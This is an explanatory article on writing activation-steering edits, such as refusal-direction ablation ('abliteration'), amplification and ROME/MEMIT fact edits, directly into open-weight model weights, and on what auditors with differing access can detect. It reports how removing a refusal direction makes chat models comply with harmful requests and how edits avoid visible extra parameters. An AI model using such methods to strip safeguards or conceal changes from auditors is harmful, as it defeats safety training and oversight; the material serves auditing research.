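# Writing activation edits into released model weights, and what this means for auditing models

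## Activations, weights and open-weight releases

A large language model consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with the user's text in a fixed order. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one prompt to the next. To produce an answer, the program also computes many intermediate numbers, which depend on the prompt and last only until the answer is complete. A vector of these intermediate numbers, taken at one point in the computation, is called an activation.

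Anyone who can run a model on their own machine can change its behaviour by editing its weights or its activations. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods of changing behaviour by what they alter: fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations during the run. These categories are useful, but they overlap, because engineers can rewrite some steering interventions as changes to the weights. The ordinary program then produces the steered behaviour with no extra code. An intervention rewritten this way is a compiled edit, and it needs no further training. Since developers publish weight files that strangers download, alter and publish again, an auditor may well have a file that contains a compiled edit without knowing it.

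### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

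The starting vector, or embedding, comes from a table with one entry per token. Each layer then has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. Both add their output to the stream x:

x̃ = x + Attn(x)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token. These equations follow *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) and omit some detail, notably a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each part uses it.

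By convention, a layer "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it, and both words refer to matrix multiplications. Layers write only by addition, so what one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer writes its negative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still starts from this picture, in which any component's output can affect any later component, no matter how many layers separate them.

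Only a few kinds of matrix, called writing matrices, write to the stream. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual three: the token embedding, the output matrix of each attention part and the output matrix of each MLP (its "down-projection"). Arditi and colleagues add the positional embedding matrix, which some designs have, and any output biases, constant vectors added after the multiplication. Other matrices, such as those that determine which earlier tokens attention draws on, read from the stream without writing to it.

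### Directions

A single entry of the stream means little by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions, where a direction is a unit vector r in activation space associated with some concept or behaviour. The component of an activation x along r is the number rᵀx.

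The commonest way to estimate a direction is to subtract one average from another. Glass and colleagues wanted a direction for brevity. They ran each model on prompts that asked for a very brief answer and on prompts that drew long ones, recorded the activation at the end of each prompt, averaged within each set and took the difference:

v = mean(brief) − mean(long), r = v / ‖v‖

Suppose the stream had only two entries, and the averages were (3, 5) for brief and (0, 1) for long. The difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r is (0.6, 0.8).

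Averaging cancels out the subject of each prompt but keeps every difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. If all the brief prompts contain an extra sentence of instruction, part of r may reflect the presence of that sentence rather than length. The subtraction also returns some vector for any two sets of prompts, even if they differ in nothing the model represents. So a direction is a guess until somebody changes the component along it and checks whether the behaviour changes too.

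The method is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions. The hypothesis doesn't have to hold for every concept for the method to work. Glass and colleagues mention the days of the week, which models can represent as a circle, and no single direction captures a position on a circle. Ostermann and colleagues rely on the weaker claim that roughly linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to work.

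### Changing activations while the model runs

Activation addition adds a fixed vector to the activations:

x' = x + c r

where c sets the strength. Directional ablation removes the component along r:

x' = x − r rᵀx

The second formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The term rᵀx is the component of x along r. Multiplying it by r gives the part of x that lies along r, and the subtraction removes that part from x. With r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the component is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, the part along r is (1.2, 1.6), and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6). The remainder's component along r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

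Addition with c = 3 would move a component of 2 along r to 5 and a component of zero to 3, so it can introduce a component that the activation lacked. Ablation sets every component along r to zero, so it can only remove what was already there, and it leaves an activation unchanged if it had no component along r.

Arditi and colleagues used both operations on refusal, the habit of chat models of declining harmful requests. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, they estimated one direction per model from harmful and harmless instructions. When they ablated it throughout the model, refusal rates fell sharply. When they added the difference vector, the models refused harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga could be dangerous. These opposite effects are good evidence that the direction helps cause refusal and does not merely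 accompany it. The finding is the main reason compiled edits concern safety auditors. Weight orthogonalisation, the weight version of the ablation, is called abliteration when it targets refusal.

While the model runs, though, both operations exist only as code. A programmer attaches a short function, usually called a hook, to some point in the model, and the function receives the activation and returns an altered one. Once the hook is removed, the next answer comes from the original model, because the weights never changed. Ostermann and colleagues count this reversibility among the strengths of steering. Having the intervention in code is also convenient for an inspector, who can find it by reading the program.

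### Rank and singular values

Model weights are stored in matrices, and work on detecting changes to them often uses two measures of a matrix. One is its rank, the number of independent directions in which its outputs can point. For example, in the two-by-two matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2), the second column is twice the first, so every output is a multiple of (2, 1). The matrix therefore has rank one, and it is the product of the column (2, 1) and the row (1, 2). If the bottom-right entry were 3, neither column would be a multiple of the other, and the rank would be two.

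Rank is a blunt measure, since the altered matrix is still very nearly the old one. Singular values show how nearly. A singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which every u and v is a unit vector, the u's are at right angles to one another, and so are the v's. The sizes σ are the singular values. The first matrix has singular values 5 and 0. The altered one has about 5.46 and 0.37, so a single piece accounts for almost all of it.

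In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) apply this decomposition to each matrix of the weight difference, which is a checkpoint's weights minus those of the model it came from. They treat the pieces with the largest singular values as clues to what the later training added. The matrix r rᵀ in the ablation formula also has rank one, and its only non-zero singular value is 1.

### Releases and derivatives

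An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places such releases on a scale that runs from models no outsider can access, through models that users can reach only over the internet, to models published with their code and training data. For most so-called open-source models, the developer publishes the weights but not the training data.

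A developer cannot take back model weights once it has released them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* by contrasting two OpenAI models. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI returned all users to an earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Copies of such a model pass between many people, who modify them repeatedly, and Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

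A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, and a checkpoint made from another is called a derivative. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, labels four kinds of derivative. The most familiar is the fine-tune, made by training an existing model on additional data. Full fine-tuning may change every weight.

Adapters are the economical alternative. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original matrix W₀ and train only a small addition to it:

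W = W₀ + BA

B has few columns and A has few rows, so their product has low rank. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can suffice on GPT-3, where the full rank can be as high as 12,288. In one configuration, the file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. B and A together form a LoRA adapter, which can be kept in its own file. Alternatively, its owner can compute W₀ + BA once and store the result as ordinary weights. Only someone who still has B and A can then recover W₀ by subtracting BA.

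Merging models requires no training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines it as combining the parameters of several networks into a single model, and the simplest method is to average the weights. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision. According to Hugging Face's *Quantization concepts*, a copy in 8-bit integers takes up roughly a quarter of the space of the 32-bit original. However, *ReRound* (2026) explains that a range of original values maps to the same stored level, so the original value cannot be determined from the stored number. For example, if the levels are a tenth apart, 0.18 and 0.23 both become 0.2.

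None of the four labels is specific to weight edits, so a directly edited checkpoint must either carry a label that does not describe it or go unlabeled. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, a derivative's parent is recorded in a line of metadata that the uploader can fill in, so an auditor should treat it as the uploader's statement. There are many such statements. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* traces family trees among 1.86 million models on the site, and Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B alone in July 2025.

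### What an auditor holds

Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines an audit as a formal review of whether a system or organisation conforms to relevant standards or policies. What a review of a model can find depends heavily on what the reviewer has access to. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines access by the artefacts an investigator can obtain rather than by the investigator's role, since the same party may hold different artefacts in different cases. This is the right approach for weight edits, and three kinds of access cover most cases.

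An auditor with only query access can send prompts and read answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this black-box access and describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Anyone testing a derivative that a company runs behind its own service has the same access, even if the parent model's weights are public. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) object in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that sampling cannot efficiently cover the space of possible inputs, so results depend on how the evaluator chooses to prompt. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts.

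An auditor who has only the checkpoint can do much more: run the model, record any activation, do calculations on the weights, and train the model further to see what behavior surfaces. Charnock and colleagues would class this as white-box access, their deepest level. *AI Forensics* defines white-box access more broadly, to include the training data and the pipeline that produced the weights. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model usually has neither, and so may not know how the weights were produced.

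The best placed of the three has the checkpoint and a reference model, the trusted original to compare it with. Subtracting one from the other gives the weight difference, which includes any change to the stored weights. The right original can be hard to find, because the uploader may have named the wrong parent or none, and a merge has several parents. A quantised copy also differs from its parent in almost every weight, for reasons unrelated to behaviour.

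In their brevity experiment, Glass and colleagues built the edit into the weights of five models instead of applying it with a hook in the program. They changed each model's writing matrices so that they amplified any existing component along r, the direction they had found. On 300 prompts that called for long explanations but ended with a request for brevity, the average answer fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. An edited checkpoint runs on the same standard code as the original, and its matrices have the same shapes, so there is no hook to find. Every copy of the file contains the change, and all three auditors have to work out what in the weights or the model's answers could reveal that someone made it.

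## When a runtime intervention can be written exactly into weights

A compiled edit is exact if the edited checkpoint, running on ordinary code, gives every possible next token the same score as the original model does with the hook attached, whatever the prompt. Arditi and colleagues showed that directional ablation has an exact edit of this kind. It replaces every writing matrix W by

W' = W − r rᵀW

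and this replacement is weight orthogonalisation. Whatever W adds to the stream is a combination of its columns. The formula removes the component along r from each column, just as ablation removes it from an activation.

### The proof

Let P = I − r rᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Ablating an activation x means multiplying it by P, and the edited matrix W' is PW. The proof uses two facts about P. First, Px never has a component along r, because r is a unit vector and so rᵀPx = rᵀx − (rᵀr)(rᵀx) = 0. Second, if x has no component along r, then Px = x.

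Two copies of the model run on the same prompt. Copy A has the original weights and a hook that multiplies the stream by P after every write. Copy B has no hook, but its writing matrices are PW and its output biases are Pb.

1. Both copies start from a token's embedding e. Copy A ablates it and gets Pe. Copy B finds Pe already stored in its edited table. So the streams are equal, and neither has a component along r.
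2. Suppose the streams are still equal when the next attention part or MLP begins, and call the stream x, with rᵀx = 0. The part reads x through matrices that are the same in both copies, so its writing matrix receives the same input t in both. Copy A adds Wt + b and then ablates the sum:

   P(x + Wt + b) = Px + PWt + Pb = x + W't + b'

Copy B adds W't + b' directly to x and gets the same result.
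3. The new stream again has no component along r, so step 2 applies to every later write through the last layer. Both copies end with the same stream and, apart from rounding, compute the same scores.

Arditi and colleagues write out step 2, where the important move is replacing Px with x. The hook acts on the whole stream, including everything earlier layers wrote, while a change to W affects only what W writes. The two give the same result because the earlier layers have left nothing along r for the hook to remove.

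A small example shows the arithmetic. Take r = (0.6, 0.8), let W be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, and let t = (1, 1). Suppose the stream is empty before the write. The original matrix writes Wt = (1, 2), whose component along r is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. Ablation subtracts 2.2 r = (1.32, 1.76) and leaves (−0.32, 0.24). For the other route, r rᵀW is [[0.36, 0.96], [0.48, 1.28]], so

W' = [[0.64, −0.96], [−0.48, 0.72]]

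and W't = (0.64 − 0.96, −0.48 + 0.72) = (−0.32, 0.24), as before. The change to the matrix, −r(rᵀW), is a column times a row, so it has rank one. In a full edit every writing matrix changes by a rank-one matrix, and the column is always a multiple of r.

### Conditions for the equality

The edit has to cover every writing matrix and every output bias. Suppose someone edits W in the example but not the embedding table, and the token's embedding is r, or (0.6, 0.8). The hook would still produce (−0.32, 0.24). The edited matrix instead adds (−0.32, 0.24) to the embedding, giving (0.28, 1.04), which has a component of 1 along r that every later layer can read. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each layer holds many alternative MLPs, the output matrix of each MLP counts as a writing matrix.

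The direction must also be the same at every layer. If a hook removes r₁ after the first layer and a different r₂ after the second, the second removal deletes anything the first layer wrote along r₂, which editing the second layer's matrices cannot do. For the same reason, a hook that ablates r at only one layer has no exact equivalent in that layer's writing matrices.

Normalisation is harmless in one place and not in another. Most transformers rescale the stream before each part reads it, which doesn't affect the proof, since both copies rescale the same vector. But some families also rescale what a part writes. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) lists Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1, which normalise the outputs of the attention and MLP writing matrices before those outputs join the stream. The step divides an output u by its root-mean-square size, rms(u), and multiplies each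 entry by a trained number of its own, called the gain, γ. Even if u has no component along r, the stream then receives

(γ ⊙ r)ᵀu / rms(u)

along r, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. This is zero for every such u only when all the gains are equal.

In the example, u = (−0.32, 0.24) and rms(u) is about 0.283. With gains of 1 and 2, the stream receives (−1.13, 1.70), and the component along r returns, at 0.68. Equal gains would remove that component, but the two routes would still differ because the edit changes the rms that the normalisation divides by. With both gains at 1, the hook gives (−0.20, 0.15) and the edited matrix gives (−1.13, 0.85), which has the same direction but is more than five times as long. In a real model, r is one direction among thousands and usually accounts for little of any output, so the mismatch in length is probably much smaller. Still, weight orthogonalisation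 only approximates ablation on these families, and the accuracy of the approximation has to be measured.

Unequal gains cause a subtler problem in models that use one table both for embeddings and for the final scores. The last normalisation can bring back a component along r just before scoring. That component affects the scores in a hooked model with the original table, but not in a model with the edited table.

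### The refusal experiments

Arditi and colleagues developed weight orthogonalisation while studying refusal in 13 chat models. The models came from five families, the smallest with 1.8 billion parameters, and had learned to refuse through two kinds of safety training. For each model, the team computed many candidate directions and kept one that lowered refusal when ablated, raised it when added, and changed little on harmless prompts. They then tested that direction on instructions they had not used to choose it.

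The removal test used 100 harmful instructions and two scores. One was the share of answers that contained a stock refusal phrase, and the other was the share that a separate classifier labeled safe. On Llama-3 8B, ablation cut refusals from 95% to 1% and safe answers from 97% to 15%. The share of safe answers stayed higher because some answers neither refuse nor do harm. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one edited model generated an offer to help, followed by an explanation that the Earth is round.

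In the addition test on 100 harmless instructions, a change at a single layer was enough to make the models refuse. Arditi and colleagues also checked whether the edit merely blocked certain words. An edited Llama-3 8B repeated a sentence of refusal when asked, so it could still produce the words.

Even though r is removed exactly from these models, they can still refuse harmful requests. On a standard set of 159 such requests, the orthogonalised Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions given to a chat model before the user's text). With its default system prompt, which includes instructions to be safe, it complied with only 22.6%. Qwen 7B's rate changed little, from 74.8% without its own system prompt to 79.2% with it, and giving it Llama-2's prompt also made little difference. The results of testing an edited checkpoint can therefore depend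 heavily on the system prompt.

The edit had little effect on general ability. Across five standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, scores fell by less than 1% on average, and most of the differences were within noise. Qwen 7B had the largest drop, from 48.1% to 41.8% on school mathematics problems. But all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues suggest that its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to the kinds of questions models refuse, in which case the loss partly reflects the edit's intended effect on refusal.

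Later work has qualified the claim in their paper's title that the direction is "single". *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for directions that also control refusal but are independent of the difference-of-averages direction, meaning that ablating one barely changes how strongly the model represents the other. It found several in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating them produced more harmful answers than ablating random directions did, though the effect weakened as the search went on. The model may have only a few such directions, or the search may just get harder with each added constraint.

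The two findings are compatible, because removing one direction can be enough to disable most refusal even if other directions contribute to it. But a model may then have several possible "refusal directions", and an auditor shouldn't assume that an editor removed the one given by a difference of averages. The proof also holds for removing several directions at once. If the columns of R are unit vectors at right angles to one another, then P = I − RRᵀ has the same two properties as before, and the change to each writing matrix has a rank of at most the number of directions.

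### Partial removal and amplification

An editor may want to weaken a behaviour without abolishing it, or to strengthen it. Glass and colleagues cover both with a number a:

W' = W − a r rᵀW (partial removal, with a between 0 and 1)

W' = W + a r rᵀW (amplification)

In the example, W writes a component of 2.2 along r. Partial removal with a = 0.5 reduces it to 1.1, and amplification with a = 0.5 raises it to 3.3. Components at right angles to r don't change.

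These edits are exact too, but it is easy to misidentify the runtime intervention they match. The edit rescales each component's contribution once, when it is written. A hook on the stream would rescale that contribution again after every later write. Suppose three components each write 1 along r, and ignore any effect of one on the next. Halving each contribution gives a total of 1.5, while halving the whole stream after each write gives 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Doubling gives 6 with the edit and 14 with the hook. Full ablation gives the same result either way, because removing the part along r again changes nothing once it is zero.

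The exact counterpart of a partial edit is a hook on each component's output, before the output joins the stream. An auditor who tries to reproduce a suspected partial edit with a hook on the stream will get different numbers, even with the correct r and a. Because each hook acts only on its own matrix's output, the strength can vary from layer to layer and the edit remains exact. Glass and colleagues fitted a separate strength for each layer because, in early tests of brevity, amplifying by a = 1 everywhere produced degenerate text.

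### Activation addition and the missing bias

Glass and colleagues write that activation addition "cannot be absorbed into weights", because it adds the same vector whatever the activation is. Arditi and colleagues write that it can be absorbed, since changing the output bias of one layer's MLP adds a vector at the start of the next layer.

The disagreement is about what counts as a weight. If the word means the entries of a matrix, Glass and colleagues are right, and the proof is short. A matrix W' that did the job would have to satisfy W't = Wt + c r for every input t. Put t = 0, and the left side is zero while the right side is c r. If the word means any number stored in the checkpoint, Arditi and colleagues are right. Replacing b by b + c r gives

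x + Wt + (b + c r) = (x + Wt + b) + c r

which is exactly what the hook computes. Since a compiled edit can change any stored number, activation addition has an exact compiled form wherever there is a bias to hold it.

However, the bias is constant and acts on every token, so it cannot reproduce a hook that adds its vector only to some tokens, such as those in the model's answer.

Many current models have no such bias. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) ran into this with Gemma 3 in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, while trying to turn an instruction in the prompt into a permanent change to the model. Adding a bias keeps the edit exact, but anyone who lists the checkpoint's contents can see the extra parameter. They instead approximated the constant with a matrix.

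This can work if there is a vector q for which qᵀt is close to 1 on the inputs t that usually occur. The edited matrix W + c r qᵀ then outputs Wt + c r (qᵀt), which is close to Wt plus the desired shift c r. With q = (0.5, 0.5), the input (1, 1) gives the full shift, but (2, 1) gives one and a half times as much. Mazzawi and colleagues recorded real inputs to the MLP's output matrix and solved for the matrix change that brought the outputs closest to the desired ones across all those inputs. They also had to allow for the normalisation that Gemma 3 applies after the MLP.

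Their hardest test shows that a fitted edit can fail on inputs unlike those used to fit it. They wrote a made-up dictionary of 32 entries into a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The edited model answered 91% of questions correctly when the wording matched that used in the fit, and 42.7% when it didn't. With the dictionary in its prompt, the original model answered every question correctly in the wording used in the fit. The edit also changed other matrices in the MLP, so the fitted shift doesn't account for the whole drop in accuracy.

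Even where a bias exists, activation addition can do more damage as an edit than ablation. In experiments by Arditi and colleagues, subtracting the refusal vector stopped refusals about as well as ablation did, but it made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. On harmless answers that the original Llama-3 8B had written, the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 0.195 to 0.213 under ablation and to 0.441 under subtraction. Activations on harmless prompts have little of the refusal component, so ablation changes them little, while subtraction shifts them by the full amount, into regions where activations don't normally occur.

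### Steering that depends on the activation

Activation addition makes the same change to every activation. More elaborate methods compute a new change from each activation. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) shows that these methods do not always require code at runtime.

They first train a probe, a small classifier that scores how strongly an activation x expresses a concept. Theirs is quadratic:

f(x) = xᵀAx + wᵀx + k

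where A is a symmetric matrix, w a vector and k a number. Steering moves x in the direction in which the score rises fastest, or the opposite one to suppress the concept. That direction is the gradient, 2Ax + w, so a step of size α gives

x' = x + α(2Ax + w) = (I + 2αA)x + αw

The change depends on x, but the whole operation is affine, meaning a fixed matrix times x plus a fixed vector. If x is itself the output Wt + b of some matrix, the two steps merge into one:

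W' = (I + 2αA)W

b' = (I + 2αA)b + αw

The earlier interventions are special cases. With the score (rᵀx)² and α = −½, the step is x − r rᵀx, which is directional ablation. With the score rᵀx, the step is activation addition.

Zhu and Khalili also prove that this method works only for scores that are at most quadratic. If the steering step is affine, so is the gradient, which means the score's second derivatives are constant and the score is a polynomial of degree two at most. Steering along the gradient of a more complicated score, such as the output of a neural-network classifier, has to stay in code. The result doesn't cover every intervention, since an editor can choose an affine map without deriving it from a score. The constant αw has to go into a bias, so models without one present the same difficulty as before.

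To test whether the dependence on x mattered, they replaced the change computed for each activation with the average change over the training set. On Llama-2 7B, the share of TruthfulQA answers judged true fell from 41.6% to 38.6%, about the level of an ordinary linear probe. The benefit is modest, but the edited weights do apply a change that varies with the input, which no single steering vector could reproduce.

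The method has a limit at the residual stream. Zhu and Khalili point out that steering the stream directly also transforms the part that skips past each layer unchanged, and no stored matrix acts on that path. In symbols, an affine hook turns x + Wt into

Mx + MWt + c

and an editor can put MW and c into the layer's parameters but has nowhere to put the M in Mx. Directional ablation escapes because Mx = x once every earlier write has lost its component along r. Activation addition escapes because its M is the identity. Most other affine maps don't have this property, so on the stream they need code at runtime. Zhu and Khalili therefore attach theirs to places where a matrix is available, including the matrices that read a normalised stream.

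### Edits that only start from a steering vector

Some methods use a steering vector to plan a weight edit without trying to reproduce the effect of adding that vector. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, divide the writing matrices into small components: the output matrix of each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention part) and the output column of each MLP neuron. Every component receives its own rank-one change

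ΔW = λ v kᵀ

Here v is the steering direction for that component of the layer, scaled to unit length. The vector k determines which inputs trigger the change, and λ sets its strength. Sun and colleagues set k to Wᵀv, also scaled to unit length, so that the change is largest on inputs for which the component already writes strongly along v. They set λ according to how well the component's average output aligns with v. It is positive for components that promote the behaviour, negative for those that suppress it, and zero for those only weakly connected to it.

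Substituting k into the formula gives

ΔW = (λ / ‖Wᵀv‖) v vᵀW

which is the amplification formula again, with v for r and a separate strength for each component. Taken one at a time, then, the changes are exact compiled forms of hooks on single heads and neurons. Together they are a new intervention. Ordinary steering would have added one vector to the whole output.

The new intervention worked better than the steering it started from. Sun and colleagues used it to strengthen refusal against attacks, raise truthfulness and shorten chains of reasoning, on two models each. At matched performance on unrelated tasks, it beat the best of three steering methods by 17.2%, 9.8% and 12.2% respectively. One of the truthfulness models, Gemma 2, normalises outputs, so a change along v doesn't stay along v when it reaches the stream, but the edit still raised truthfulness. When an edit is exact, an auditor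 knows which runtime experiment would reproduce it, but an inexact edit can be just as effective.

The edits for refusal and truthfulness fell mostly on a small number of attention heads, while those for reasoning length were spread over MLP neurons in many layers. An auditor therefore can't expect every edit that began as a steering vector to change every writing matrix, as full orthogonalisation does.

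### How far ordinary training resembles steering

Fine-tuning also changes weights, and one might ask whether every fine-tune is secretly some runtime intervention. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, give a partial answer for the kind of MLP that most current models use:

MLP(h) = W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

where h is the input, φ is a fixed curve applied to each entry, and W_d is the writing matrix. Shifting the input by a small Δh changes W_g h by W_gΔh. Changing the weights by a small ΔW_g changes it by ΔW_g h. The same goes for W_u, and from there the two changes pass through the MLP in the same way. Fine-tuning has one further effect, from the change to W_d, which no shift of the input accounts for but a shift applied after the MLP can.

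This equivalence is first-order, meaning it keeps terms proportional to the change and drops terms that involve its square or higher powers. For example, the first-order approximation of (1 + ε)² is 1 + 2ε, which is off by 0.0001 when ε is 0.01 and by 0.25 when ε is 0.5. Adila and colleagues state that their result is local and may fail for large changes. Even for small changes, the two expressions having the same form doesn't guarantee that they match, because fine-tuning can change W_g and W_u independently and a single Δh would have to account for both.

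They also identify a difference that remains even for small changes and again comes from the skip path. A simplified layer computes x + W_d F(x), where F(x) is what the MLP computes before its last matrix. Fine-tuning W_d changes the second term and leaves x alone. Steering after the layer acts on the sum, so in general it can't change one term without the other. Using both fine-tuning and steering allows nearly any combination of x and F(x).

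In practice, steering can still closely resemble fine-tuning. Adila and colleagues trained small steering modules that act on the stream after every layer. Averaged over six tasks, the modules' accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning, with about 0.04% as many trained parameters. This result covers only accuracy on those tasks, and models with similar scores can still answer the same prompt differently. The modules also transform the skip path, so in general they can't be written exactly into the existing weights. Conversely, a fine-tuned checkpoint that behaves like a steered model may contain no common direction r for an auditor to find.

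## How edits to single facts differ from removing a direction

Unlike compiled steering, a fact edit is meant to change a model's answer about one fact, such as the name of a new head of government, and leave everything else alone. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the method that most later ones build on. Like weight orthogonalisation, a ROME edit adds a rank-one matrix to a writing matrix, but it changes only one such matrix and affects far fewer prompts.

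### Keys and values

Meng and colleagues first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They gave the model prompts about subjects such as the Space Needle and added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, so that the model usually stopped giving the right answer. Then they restored the original activations one place at a time. Across 1,000 facts, restoring middle-layer activations at the last token of the name did much to recover the right answer. The MLPs at that token contributed far more to the recovery than attention did.

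ROME therefore treats the MLP's output matrix W as a store of key-value pairs. The key is W's input vector, which identifies the subject, and the value is W's output vector, which carries the information recalled about that subject. ROME computes the key k by averaging the input to W at the last token of the subject's name over several short texts that end with the name. An optimiser then finds the value v, an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer. The edited matrix W' must satisfy W'k = v.

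This picture simplifies how recall works. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* that recall takes several stages, and that an editor may write a fact to a different layer from the one where the model stored it. The algebra still works, because any matrix maps k to some output and an editor can change that output.

### Deriving the update

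Many matrices satisfy W'k = v, and ROME picks the one that least disturbs the pairs already stored. Let the columns of K be the existing keys and the columns of V their values, and define

C = KKᵀ

which is the sum of kkᵀ over all the existing keys. C records how large each entry of the input tends to be and which entries tend to be large together. Nobody has a list of the keys a model learned, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the inputs that W receives on Wikipedia text. An average works as well as a sum, because any constant factor in C cancels in the final formula.

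Assume that W already fits the old pairs as well as a matrix can, so that it minimises ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

WC = VKᵀ

The edited matrix must minimise the same error while also satisfying W'k = v. The extra condition adds one term, with an unknown vector Λ:

W'C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W' − W)C = Λkᵀ. If C has an inverse, then W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Multiplying both sides by k and requiring the result to equal v gives Λ, and the update is

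W' = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

We can check this by applying W' to k. The factor (C⁻¹k)ᵀk appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so W'k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v.

For example, let W and C both be the two-by-two identity matrix, with k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 3). The old output is Wk = (1, 0), so v − Wk = (−1, 3), and the new matrix is

W' = [[0, 0], [3, 1]]

It sends (1, 0) to (0, 3), as required. The input (0, 1) still gives (0, 1).

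Inputs between these two get part of the change. For any input t, the edit adds α(v − Wk) to the output, where

α = (C⁻¹k)ᵀt / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The edited key has α = 1, the input (0, 1) has α = 0, and (0.5, 1) has α = 0.5. The edit has no threshold below which it switches off, so it is precise only if α is small for nearly all inputs.

C helps keep the edit's effect on ordinary text small. Suppose k = (1, 1). If C were the identity, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) would each get half the change. If the first entry is usually ten times as large as the second in ordinary text, C is roughly diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The input (1, 0) then gets about 1% of the change and (0, 1) about 99%. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same weighting to keep the edit from acting along directions that already vary a lot in ordinary text.

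### Fixed outputs and fixed inputs

In a rank-one change, the column determines what the change can add to the output, and the row determines how strongly each input brings it about. Written as a column times a row, the two edits are

removing a direction: W' − W = −r (Wᵀr)ᵀ

changing a fact: W' − W = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

When an editor removes a direction r, r determines the column, and the editor can't choose the row separately because it follows from r and W. Multiplying the row by an input t gives (Wᵀr)ᵀt = rᵀWt, which is the component of the original output Wt along r. The edit therefore affects any input whose original output has a component along r, whatever the topic, and it can only cancel that component.

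A fact edit instead fixes the input side of the weight change. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) notes that the rows of a ROME change all lie along (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, which comes from one subject's key. The column can be anything because v can be any vector, including one that W would never have produced. If W is the identity, removing r = (1, 0) sends the input (1, 0) to zero, while the fact edit in the example sends it to (0, 3), which is at right angles to the old output and three times as long.

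The two kinds of edit are sometimes similar. The formula Mazzawi and colleagues used to turn a prompt into a weight change also came from least squares and summed one rank-one term per example. Researchers have also compiled steering effects into weights so that they act only on chosen inputs, so a broad change in behaviour can have a trigger as narrow as a fact edit's.

### Editing many facts

ROME was built to edit one fact at a time, and repeated edits damage the model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found that it worked well on GPT-J for up to 10 edits and got worse from 32. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that a model steadily loses other facts as edits accumulate, and that some single ROME edits destabilise it.

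The 2022 paper on mass editing offers MEMIT as the remedy. MEMIT collects the new keys in a matrix K₁ and the new values in V₁, and solves for all of them together:

W' = W + (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is C multiplied by a number that sets how much the old pairs count relative to the new ones. With a single fact, this formula reduces to the ROME update with C₀ in place of C and 1 added to the denominator, so the output moves towards v without reaching it. In the earlier example, with C₀ as the identity, the output for k would be (0.5, 1.5), halfway between the old value and the new one.

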